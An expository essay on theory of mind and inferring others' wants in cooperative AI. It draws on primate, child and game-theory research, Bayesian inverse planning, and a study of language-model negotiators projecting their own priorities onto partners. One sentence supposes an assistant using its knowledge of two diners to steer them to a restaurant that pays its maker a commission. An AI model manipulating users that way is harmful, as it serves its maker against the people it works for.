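# Theory of Mind and Reasoning About What Others Want in Cooperative AI

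## What it means to reason about what others want

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute wants, beliefs and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. People rely on it whenever they have to fit their plans to someone else's. For example, a host guesses what a guest would like to eat, and a driver brakes for a pedestrian staring at a phone because the pedestrian probably does not know the car is there. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the late 1970s. AI researchers are interested too, because machines now act for people and alongside them, and it is not obvious how much a machine needs to understand about a person's mind to be useful to that person.

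A *want* is a preference or goal that ranks outcomes for an agent, whether or not the agent acts on it. A *belief* is something the agent takes to be true, correctly or not. An *intention* is a plan the agent has settled on to bring about an outcome. An AI system can easily mistake a want for an intention. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) imagines a user who tells an AI system how much they would like an expensive new car. A system that buys the car makes this mistake, because the user may only have been ready to open a savings account.

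Thoughts about minds can contain other thoughts about minds. The *order* of a thought is the number of minds nested in it. "Ben wants pasta" is first order, and "Ben thinks Ana wants curry" is second order.

### A dinner for two

Ana and Ben plan to have dinner together on Friday. Ana prefers a Thai restaurant, Ben prefers an Italian one, and an AI assistant has to book the table.

Ana prefers Thai food to Italian, and Ben prefers Italian to Thai. Both would rather eat together at the other's favourite restaurant than alone at their own, so their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Game theorists call such a situation *mixed-motive*.

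Then the assistant asks Ben what he would like, and he answers "anything is fine". He still wants Italian, but he intends to go along with Thai because he thinks Ana wants it and he does not want to stand in her way. Understanding his answer requires the second-order thought "Ben thinks Ana wants Thai". An assistant that can represent only Ben's own want will record "no preference", and it will probably still have that record the next time he and Ana go out.

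A *norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. Ana and Ben take turns choosing, and Ana chose last time, so the choice on Friday is Ben's, whatever either of them wants. Ben may let Ana choose, but she would not do so without his agreement.

Suppose the assistant takes Ben at his word and books the Thai restaurant. Ana assumes Ben picked it. Halfway through dinner she finds out that he did not, and that she has in effect had two turns in a row. Ben meant to be generous, Ana meant to respect his turn, and the assistant acted on the only answer it had. An outsider who saw only the booking could not tell whether Ana had pushed for the restaurant, Ben had given in, or the assistant had made a mistake. Telling these apart requires knowing what each of them wanted, believed and intended.

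The assistant's *partner model* is whatever it represents about Ana's and Ben's wants, beliefs and likely actions. It may describe both people in detail or be a single line in a file.

### Sarah and the bananas

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one, meaning whether they attribute mental states to themselves and others. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe a mental state directly, and someone who infers one can use it to predict behaviour.

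Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had long experience with laboratory tasks and television. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. In one tape the bananas hung out of reach from the ceiling, and in another they lay outside the cage behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The experimenters froze each tape at the end and gave her two photographs, one of which showed the man solving the problem. She chose that photograph in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors involved the cement blocks.

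Sarah may have understood that the man wanted the bananas, or she may have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. She may also have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do there, which Premack and Woodruff called empathy. On that account, she grasps the man's purpose but infers nothing about what he knows. To test the empathy explanation, they filmed the same problems with two actors, her favourite trainer, Keith, and a man they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection. Given a choice between photographs of success and failure, she chose success all eight times for Keith but only twice for Bill. If she had only been imagining herself in the cage, her choices should not have depended on who was in it.

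This counts against empathy as an explanation, but it is odd support for a theory of mind because, as Premack and Woodruff recognized, Sarah may just have been choosing what she would like to see happen to each man. They then tested whether she expected different competence from an adult and a four-year-old. She chose the correct solution five times out of six for each, so they called the outcome indeterminate.

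Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the experiments that had followed. They concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and intentions, and what others see and know, but found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. Newer work has put that limit in doubt. Discover Wildlife describes an experiment in which apes expected an actor to search for an object where he had last seen it, although the apes knew it was no longer there.

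The easiest way to guess what someone wants is to imagine being in their place. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should start this way, by simulating them with its own thinking process. This works for the man reaching for bananas, because nearly everyone who reaches for food wants to get it. But if Ana asks herself what she would want in Ben's place, she will wrongly guess Thai unless she has already learned his taste some other way.

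### From wants and beliefs to predictions

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behavior from beliefs and wants that he thought everyone already uses. We treat the thing in question as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict behavior from a thing's physical constitution and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. The design stance is enough for an alarm clock, because we can expect it to ring at the time set on its dial without knowing whether it has springs or a battery inside.

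Dennett also gave rules for deciding which beliefs and wants to attribute to an agent. One should assume the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience so far. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. For wants, one starts with a basic list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the agent believes is a good way to achieve them.

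Attributing beliefs and desires to people lets us predict much of what they do. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs. Gardner's husband phones to say he will be home within the hour with his boss. She repeats this back and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist who tracked every particle could predict this too, but only after computing every turn and near-collision on the way.

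The same analysis applies to Ben. He has heard Ana praise Thai food, so he ought to believe that she wants it, and he wants the evening to go well for her. A rational agent with that belief and that desire would defer to her, and saying "anything is fine" is a common way to do so.

The procedure is weakest at working out what people want, which is what the assistant most needs to know. Rationality doesn't require anyone to prefer a particular cuisine, so the assistant can't derive Ben's taste for Italian food from his place in the world. It has to infer that taste from what he says or does. Inferring wants from actions is called inverse planning and has its own literature. Words are an imperfect source too. Dennett pointed out that language often makes people state wants more exactly than they have them, as when a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Similarly,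 when Ana says "Thai", she may mean that she would like something spicy.

The assistant could perhaps predict choices from the pattern of past bookings alone, without reasoning about what anyone wants. If Ben has given way ten times, a system that has merely counted will correctly forecast that he will go along with Thai again, but it will have no way to tell that he would rather not. Cuzzolin has this difference in mind when asking that a machine theory of mind explain behaviour as well as predict it.

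The stance applies to machines as well as to people. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense, though he said this view had won few converts. One can use the stance without accepting that view. Street does so with large language models, arguing that treating a model as if it had beliefs and wants is justified as far as it helps people predict the model, but can mislead them where the model works very differently from a person.

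### How children come by it

Children acquire these layers in a fairly regular order. Wellman and Liu (2004) gave preschoolers a set of short tasks, and the easiest tested whether they understood that people can want different things. In the version that Success for Kids with Hearing Loss published as *The Theory of Mind Scale* (2014), the child says whether she would like a carrot or a cookie, learns that a toy figure called Mr. Jones prefers the other one, and says which snack he will choose. Children next learn that people can have different beliefs, then that someone may not know a thing, then that someone may believe something false, and last that people can feel one emotion and show another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the same order across hundreds of children, all of them in North America and Europe. In the best-known false-belief task, which The Transmitter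 retells in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Sally leaves her ball in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the child must say where Sally will look. Children begin to master such tasks at around four, according to Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020). Second-order belief takes longer. In a story from Perner and Wimmer (1985), an ice-cream seller tells John that he is leaving the park, and later tells Mary as well, without John's knowledge. John therefore thinks Mary believes the seller is still in the park, which children understand at about six, according to Grueneisen and colleagues (2015).

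By this timetable, a four-year-old might work out that Ben wants pasta while Ana wants curry, but she would probably be six before she recognized the politeness in "anything is fine."

### Why understanding is only one part of cooperation

Cooperative AI research tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a programme for this research and distinguished it from AI alignment, the attempt to make a machine's preferences match what its human intends. An assistant that works only for Ana raises an alignment problem, but if it must also do right by Ben, the problem becomes one of cooperation because two people's wants count.

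Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that cooperation draws on: understanding of other agents, communication with them, credible commitments, and institutions, meaning shared rules that range from informal norms to legal systems. They use a small game to show what understanding contributes. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between working on problem C and problem D. Column prefers C. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. Each cell of the payoff table lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

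| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row picks D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. If Row knows this, Row also picks C and both get 1. If not, Row has to estimate the probability *p* that Column picks C. Row's expected payoff is *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) from C and 1 − *p* from D, so C is better only when *p* is above 11/21, or about 0.52. A Row who thinks Column is equally likely to pick C or D will therefore pick D. Column still picks C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, whereas both would have gotten 1 if Row had known what Column wanted.

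In other games, knowing what the other player wants is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does badly, while hunting hares is safe. Each may know exactly what the other wants and still hunt hares for fear that the other will. Talking beforehand largely solves this problem. It doesn't solve Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve, because either can announce that they will drive on and the other can pretend not to have heard. It helps if one driver can commit to driving on by making it visibly impossible for themselves to swerve. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who understand each other completely will both defect and get 0, though they could have had 1 each by cooperating. They need a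 conditional commitment or a change in the game, such as repeated play.

Dafoe and colleagues define "understanding" broadly, so that it covers any agent whose behaviour adequately takes account of what others will do, even if the agent never represents their wants or beliefs. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It does well with many partners, and blind evolution could have produced it. So one can agree that cooperation requires understanding in this broad sense and still doubt that it requires a model of what the partner wants.

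More reasoning about the other player can even do harm. Suppose both players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. Both will defect in the tenth round because they have no later cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they will defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. This argument requires each player to know the length of the game, to know that the other knows it, and so on to a depth of at least ten. Players with fewer levels of this knowledge can go on cooperating for a while.

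Suppose the assistant had no partner model and simply alternated, Thai one month and Italian the next. On Friday Ben would get his pasta and Ana would be content that it was his turn, even though the assistant had not represented what either of them wanted. If simple rules like this generally work as well as a partner model, cooperation does not require one. A partner model is not clearly sufficient either, since an assistant that knew what both diners wanted could use that knowledge to steer them to whichever restaurant pays its maker a commission. But alternating would not help when Ana has a cold and wants soup, or when the Italian restaurant is closed and Ben has to say what he would like instead. A partner model may be useful only in some situations, in which case we would want to know which ones.

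## Inferring another's wants from what they do

Ben has told the assistant that anything is fine, so it has to learn his taste some other way. Suppose his phone shows that last week he walked past a Thai restaurant near his office and ate at an Italian one farther on. Most people would conclude that he wanted Italian food. If he had stopped at the Thai place, they would be less sure what he wanted, because it was on his way. *Inverse planning* makes this reasoning exact. The observer asks which wants and beliefs would make the action a sensible choice.

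Inferring wants from actions is harder than planning actions from wants, because many different wants can lead to the same action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns around and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand such as posting a letter, or she may just be erratic. Her movements alone don't show which explanation is right, so an observer has to start with assumptions about what people tend to want and how they pursue it.

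### Working out Ben's taste from his walk

The observer first needs a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each possible want before seeing the action. The assistant knows nothing about Ben's taste, so it gives Italian and Thai 0.5 each.

It also needs a model of how wants produce choices. Let the food Ben wants be worth 3 to him and the other food 1, and subtract 1 for the longer walk. If he wants Italian, the Italian restaurant has a utility of 3 − 1 = 2 and the Thai one 1. If he wants Thai, the Thai restaurant has a utility of 3 and the Italian one 1 − 1 = 0. A perfectly rational Ben would always choose the restaurant with the higher utility. Real people are less consistent, so the model makes the probability of each choice proportional to *e* raised to its utility. Under this rule, known as *softmax*, Ben usually picks the better option but picks the worse one more often when their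 utilities are close.

| | Italian (far) is worth | Thai (near) is worth | Chance he goes to the Italian | Chance he goes to the Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben wants Italian** | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| **Ben wants Thai** | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Bayes' rule then combines the two. The probability of a want, given the choice, is proportional to the prior probability of that want times the chance that someone with that want would choose this way:

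P(want | choice) ∝ P(choice | want) × P(want)

Ben went to the Italian restaurant. The weights are 0.5 × 0.731 for wanting Italian and 0.5 × 0.047 for wanting Thai, so the probability that he wants Italian is about 0.94. If he had stopped at the Thai restaurant, the weights would have been 0.5 × 0.953 for Thai and 0.5 × 0.269 for Italian, and the probability that he wants Thai would have been only about 0.78. This is lower because even if he wanted Italian, he would stop at the Thai restaurant more than a quarter of the time to save himself the walk.

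The difference between 0.94 and 0.78 comes entirely from the walk. An assistant that ignored distance would be 0.88 sure of Ben's taste in both cases, which is too cautious in the first and too confident in the second.

The prior matters as well. Suppose the observer is Ana, who loves Thai food and so starts out 0.9 sure that Ben does too. Ben is about fifteen times as likely to take the longer walk if he wants Italian as he is if he wants Thai, so seeing him take it multiplies Ana's odds on Italian by about fifteen. Her probability for Italian rises from 0.1 to 0.63. She now thinks Italian is more likely, but she is much less certain than the assistant.

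How much an observer can learn from a choice also depends on how consistent the observer thinks people are. Baker and colleagues represent this consistency by a number β, which multiplies every utility before the softmax. With β = 2, the assistant would be more than 0.99 sure if Ben walked to the Italian place and 0.89 sure if he stopped at the Thai place. As β approaches zero, Ben's choices become random and the assistant learns nothing from them.

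Once the assistant has estimated what Ben wants, it can predict his choices in places he has never been. If a Thai and an Italian restaurant stood side by side in a new place, it would predict that he chooses the Italian one with probability 0.83, averaging over what he might want. A system that only counted past visits would have no data for this prediction.

### Whether people reason this way

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's guesses follow this calculation. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot, which the experimenters described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. In the model, every step carries a small penalty, so the alien tends to take the shortest path to its goal.

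Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just beyond the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path did not make that goal seem less likely, because the alien had no shortcut to pass up. Ben's walk past the Thai restaurant is evidence of what he wants because he, too, passed up an available option.

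The model that best predicted people's ratings allowed the alien to change its goal now and then. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97, and at 0.95 in a second experiment, where people judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on its path. For a model with a single fixed goal, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.57.

These numbers are less impressive when compared with those of a crude rule that Baker and colleagues also tested. The rule assumes that the alien wants whatever it has most recently moved toward, and it reached 0.96 and 0.91. So for most paths, people could guess the goal without inverse planning. The rule failed when the latest steps pointed equally to two goals but the earlier steps favored one. In those cases, people used the whole path, as inverse planning does.

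The aliens could see the entire maze, so the volunteers did not have to infer the aliens' beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to people who may act on false beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus but is not there that day. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They inferred both a false belief and a want for something that was not in the scene.

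Inferring wants and beliefs together takes a longer version of the same calculation. The observer considers combinations of wants and starting beliefs, works out what the student would see at each point on his walk and how that would change his beliefs, then calculates how likely each step would be. Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for the student's wants and 0.78 for his beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. When they removed the model's penalty for walking, the correlation for wants fell to 0.75. When the model assumed the student already knew where every truck was, it fell to 0.72, and the model could no longer predict people's ratings of his beliefs at all. A rule based only on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on wants (0.62).

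Both studies used small groups from MIT for these ratings. The analysis also excluded five of the original 78 food-truck scenarios because no rational student would have taken the paths they showed. The model therefore describes how people interpret rational behaviour but leaves open how they interpret irrational behaviour.

### Projection

Ana based her 0.9 for Thai on her own taste. *Projection* is attributing one's own wants or knowledge to someone else without evidence. It can serve as a first guess, but it is a serious mistake when Ana has evidence about Ben and still answers from her own taste.

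Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, looked for this mistake in toddlers. They offered 159 children, aged about 14 or 18 months, a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. With about half the children, she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and with the rest she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Neither the gesture nor the words indicated which bowl she meant, so the child had to work out what she wanted from her earlier reactions.

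Of the 18-month-olds who gave her something, 73% gave her the food she had liked. They did nearly as well when she wanted broccoli (69%) as when she wanted crackers (76%). The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had liked. They were right 54% of the time overall, but only 13% of the time when she wanted broccoli.

That 87% is seven children out of eight. Most of the 14-month-olds (68%) gave the experimenter nothing, and they held back more often when she had enjoyed the broccoli than when she had enjoyed the crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik thought some of them may have noticed that her taste differed from theirs but not known what to do about it. Performance also varied with age among the 18-month-olds. When the experimenter wanted broccoli, the younger half were wrong 50% of the time and the older half 8% of the time.

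Repacholi and Gopnik doubted that the older children were just trying to bring back the experimenter's happy face without knowing what she wanted, since the children seemed to find her disgusted face more interesting and often laughed at it. They also noticed that some 18-month-olds held out a food and then snatched it back, but only when the food was crackers and the experimenter wanted them.

Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, based a training study for infants on the experiment to find out what kind of evidence leads a child to see that tastes differ. They cite two further studies, from 2011 and 2014, as evidence of a shift between 14 and 18 months. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) also cite numerous experiments suggesting that children come to understand other people's desires between the ages of one and two, but they describe a second body of evidence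 that conflicts with this account. The order of development (children first assume everyone likes crackers, then recognize that some people like broccoli) seems better established than the exact ages.

### Language models that read their own wants into a partner

Language models also project their own wants onto others. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate with each other, then tested how well the models had understood each other's wants. The researchers had written those wants themselves, so they could mark every answer right or wrong.

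Each of their 40 scenarios was a job offer or a supply contract with five issues to settle and five possible outcomes for each issue, which makes 3,125 possible deals. Each agent got a private table that divided 100 points among the issues. Two issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, which made trades worthwhile. On the third, the two sides wanted opposite things and cared equally. The fourth hardly mattered to either side. On the fifth, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed. Two people would miss an issue like this if both wanted to eat at seven but each offered to eat at nine for the other's sake.

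The models reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, in about six turns on average. The transcripts would have looked like polite and competent bargaining to any reader. Li and colleagues judged the deals by comparing them with a deal picked at random from all those that both sides would have accepted. A deal is *Pareto optimal* if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

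| | Deals the models made | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Shared-interest issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The models did slightly better than chance on joint value, but on the other two measures the difference from chance was too small to distinguish from zero. Six turns of conversation had not helped them find the one issue on which they already agreed. Lying was not the main reason, since the loss was 19.5% when Li and colleagues told the agents to be honest about their priorities and 21.6% when the agents were allowed to misrepresent them.

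The researchers then ran 2,880 probes on the frozen transcripts. In each probe, a model read a transcript and reported what one of the negotiators wanted. When the model answered from the other negotiator's perspective, it correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five issues. Its confidence barely differed between correct and incorrect answers, averaging 0.54 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong.

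To test for projection, Li and colleagues gave the transcript to an outsider with its own points table. In one version the outsider's priorities matched those of the negotiator it had to describe, and in the other they were opposed. The transcript was identical, so an outsider relying only on that evidence should have given the same answer both times. The outsider was right 66.6% of the time with matching priorities and 51.6% with opposed ones, a shift of 15 percentage points. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone made a difference of 5.3 points. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference, although the model predicted that a senior negotiator would hold out for slightly more.

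Most of the 15 points came from the matching version. With its original table, the outsider was right 53.8% of the time, barely more often than with opposed priorities. Its accuracy rose when the preference it was given was also the correct answer. Li and colleagues conclude that a theory-of-mind test will overstate a model's ability if the people in it want what the model has been told to want. It is less clear why the model answers this way. It may reason from its own preferences, as a toddler with crackers seems to, or it may simply repeat the numbers it was given. An assistant that did either would be bad at judging what a user with unusual tastes wants.

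Li and colleagues attribute the poor deals to projection, but their own figures give some reason to doubt that. A negotiator who projected its wants onto its partner should easily find the shared-interest issue, because the partner does want the same thing there. The models instead treated that issue as a conflict. Human negotiators often make this mistake too, and psychologists call it the *incompatibility bias*. Changing the outsider's priorities also barely affected how often it spotted the shared interest (34.1% with matching priorities, 35.3% with opposed ones). The models seem to have projected their priorities onto the other side while assuming that it wanted the opposite outcome on each issue.

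Another probe asked an agent what its partner believed the agent wanted most. The answer matched the partner's actual belief 72.5% of the time, although such beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the conversation better than they follow the wants behind it. Both agents can draw the same wrong conclusion from the transcript they share, and each will then be right about what the other thinks.

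The audit doesn't establish how much a better partner model would have helped. The half of the negotiations with more accurate partner models captured the shared interest more often (26.7% against 18.8%) but lost nearly as much value overall (20.0% against 21.3%). Since the researchers measured accuracy only after the deals were done, they don't claim that it caused the difference. The paper also doesn't name the two "model families" that negotiated or the single reader used for all the probes, so it's unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 would do better.

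### When a want and a mistake look the same

The calculation about Ben's dinner assumed that he usually picks what is better for him. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without any assumption of this kind, an observer could learn nothing about someone's wants, even with unlimited observations.

They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it, so that p(R) = π. But any reward function can fit everything the person has done or will do, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

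The candidate rewards here can disagree about everything. More data won't separate them, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This differs from the more familiar ambiguity of doubling all of Ben's utilities or adding 5 to each. Those changes don't affect his ranking of the restaurants, so an assistant doesn't need to know which version is right.

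Ben's walk shows how this can happen. If we reverse the sign of every utility, a Ben who wanted Italian now prefers Thai and likes long walks. If we also reverse his planning, he tends to pick whatever is worse for him. The Italian restaurant is now worth −2 and the Thai one −1, and he still chooses the Italian one with probability 0.73. Every choice he makes is equally likely under both accounts, so Bayes' rule can never change the odds between them.

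Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to reject the reversed Ben, ridiculous as that theory seems. The principle does resolve many similar difficulties in science. But Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them, and find that reversing Ben adds almost no length, since the program needs only a couple of minus signs.

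Other absurd accounts may even be simpler than the truth. In one, Ben wants nothing and just behaves as he does. In another, he is perfectly rational and wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what he is about to do. Written as a program, either account is barely longer than a description of his behaviour, and no program that reproduces his behaviour can be much shorter than that. A sensible account has to include much more. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates people's wants from their errors would have to specify how strong the effect is in each case.

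Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are close to the simplest available, given a reasonable programming language, but they only argue, without proof, that the sensible one is more complicated. If someone found a short procedure for telling wants from errors, that part of the argument would fail. Simplicity still wouldn't rule out the reversed Ben, because he is always about as simple as the real one.

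They also give an example in which both accounts are believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. She calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may be fond of Bob, want him to win, and trust his confident manner, which suggests that he will. Opposite wants can lead to the same call if Alice judges Bob's hand differently in each case.

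A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that in physics, if two theories make identical predictions, one can use either. But an assistant trying to please Alice has to choose between theories about what she wants even if they predict the same behavior, because it has to decide whether to help her win.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Since people can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone, they must share some assumptions about what people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine could start from a few such assumptions and learn the rest from data.

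The calculation about Ben shows that modest assumptions can be enough to infer what someone wants from what they do. It assumed that he is more likely to choose what is better for him, which rules out both the reversed Ben and the Ben who wants nothing. It also assumed that his wants concern food and walking, which rules out the Ben who only wants to do whatever he does. Given these assumptions, a single walk raised the assistant's probability from 0.5 to 0.94.

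Inverse planning's success in the laboratory supports this reply less than it may seem to. The maze and food-truck experiments tested whether the model agrees with human observers. The aliens and the student were animations with no wants, so the experiments show that people share the model's assumptions but don't show whether those assumptions are true. Baker and colleagues think they may well be true of someone walking to get food, an ancient problem that people probably plan well. They also suspect that people apply the same assumptions to decisions that others plan badly, and so overestimate how rational those others are.

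The assistant can easily allow for noise in Ben's choices, but a mistake that he repeats is harder to allow for. Suppose he loves Thai food but wrongly believes that the Thai restaurant near his office is closed on Fridays, so every Friday he walks on to the Italian place. The assistant assumes that he knows which restaurants are open, so each visit multiplies its odds that he prefers Italian by fifteen. After three Fridays, it wrongly puts those odds at more than 3,600 to 1.

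To fix this, the model of Ben can include false beliefs, as the food-truck model does, or particular weaknesses. The assistant could then mention that the Thai place is open on Fridays and see where Ben goes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that infers people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This approach works only for errors the designer thought to include. For dinner, modest assumptions and a few observations are probably enough. They are less safe where people make mistakes that nobody has described yet, and in those cases the assistant should stay unsure for longer than its calculations indicate.

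It could also ask Ben what he wants, but to learn from an answer like "anything is fine", it needs a model of how what Ben wants affects what he says.

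## Reasoning about what others think one wants

Ben's walk past the Thai restaurant was good evidence of his taste because he had no reason to think about anyone else. But he chose his answer to the assistant with Ana in mind, so an observer can interpret it only with a model of Ben that includes Ben's model of Ana.

Models like this can nest indefinitely. If Ben's choice depends on what he expects Ana to do, and hers depends on what she expects him to do, each has to predict the other's prediction. Every practical method stops at some depth, and going deeper does not always improve the results.

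### Dinner without a phone

Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to eat together tonight but not where. Their phones are dead, and neither remembers whose turn it is to choose. A call would make the place common knowledge, but without one, each has to pick a restaurant without knowing the other's choice. Each values dinner together at 3 if it is at their own favourite restaurant and 2 if it is at the other's favourite, and dinner alone at 1 and 0 respectively. Each does best to go wherever they expect the other to be.

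*Level-k reasoning* is the simplest model of how they might think. At level 0, a person ignores the other and goes to their own favourite. At level 1, a person assumes the other is at level 0 and makes the best reply. At level 2, a person assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. If A(k) is Ana's choice at level k and B(k) is Ben's, then:

A(0) = Thai, B(0) = Italian

A(k) = best reply to B(k − 1) = B(k − 1)

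B(k) = best reply to A(k − 1) = A(k − 1)

Substituting one line into the other gives A(k) = A(k − 2), so Ana's choice repeats every two levels. She goes to the Thai restaurant at even levels and the Italian one at odd levels, and Ben does the reverse.

| | Ben at 0 | Ben at 1 | Ben at 2 | Ben at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana at 0** | miss | meet at Thai | miss | meet at Thai |
| **Ana at 1** | meet at Italian | miss | meet at Italian | miss |
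| **Ana at 2** | miss | meet at Thai | miss | meet at Thai |
| **Ana at 3** | meet at Italian | miss | meet at Italian | miss |

The two diners meet only when one reasons at an odd level and the other at an even level. If both are at level 0, each sits alone in their own favourite restaurant, and if both are at level 1, each sits alone in the other's favourite. Two people at level 10 do no better than two people at level 0. If only Ben moves up from level 0 to level 1, they meet, but if he then moves up to level 2, they miss each other again.

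Drawing the two from a large population doesn't help either. If a fraction *p* of people reason at odd levels, two strangers with Ana's and Ben's tastes meet with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than the one half they would get by each tossing a coin.

In level-k reasoning, each player makes the odd assumption that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) drops this assumption and has each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels. *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) reports that Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated about 20% of players to be at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with fewer at each higher level.

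We can apply these shares to the dinner problem. With the payoffs above, Ana should go to the Thai restaurant if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that Ben will be there. At level 2, she thinks Ben is at level 0 or level 1, and he goes to the Thai restaurant only if he is at level 1. The chance of that is 33/53, or 62%, so she goes there. At level 3 the chance is 33/78, or 42%, so she goes there again, although level-k reasoning would have sent her to the Italian restaurant. At higher levels the chance never falls below 33%. Everyone except the level-1 reasoners therefore chooses their own favourite, so the people who think furthest ahead make the same choice as those who don't think about the other person at all. Two people meet only if exactly one of them is at level 1, which has a probability of 2 × 0.33 × 0.67, or 44%. This is slightly worse than the 50% they would get by tossing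 coins, though the exact figure means little because the shares come from other games.

### Learning how the other person learns

If Ana and Ben miss each other tonight, they can try again next week and learn from what happened. Devaine and colleagues modelled this kind of learning with a family of simulated players called *k-ToM*, where *k* is the depth of the player's reasoning.

A 0-ToM player treats its partner's choices as tosses of a biased coin whose bias may drift, without attributing a mind to the partner. It keeps a running estimate of that bias. If it assumes the bias never drifts, its estimate is how often the partner has made each choice.

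Two players of this kind can miss each other forever. Suppose Ana and Ben each start by counting one imaginary visit by the other to each restaurant. After three evenings alone in the Thai restaurant, Ana has counted one Thai visit by Ben out of five. That is below one in four, so on the fourth evening she tries the Italian place. Ben has been counting the same way, so he tries the Thai place that same evening. Ana's count for Thai is now two out of six, which is above one in four, so she goes back there, and Ben goes back to the Italian place.

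A 1-ToM player assumes that the partner is a 0-ToM player. If Ana is a 1-ToM player, she can work out what Ben has learned from her visits, because she knows which ones he has seen. She can't observe how quickly he revises his estimates or how consistently he acts on them, so she has to infer both from his choices. She can then predict which evening Ben will switch from the Italian restaurant to the Thai one, and meet him there.

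A player at level 2 or above does not know how deeply the partner reasons, only (it assumes) that the partner is shallower than itself. It gives each lower level κ a probability λ(κ) and averages over them to predict the next choice:

P(Ben goes Thai) = Σ λ(κ) × P(Ben goes Thai | he is at level κ), summed over κ < k

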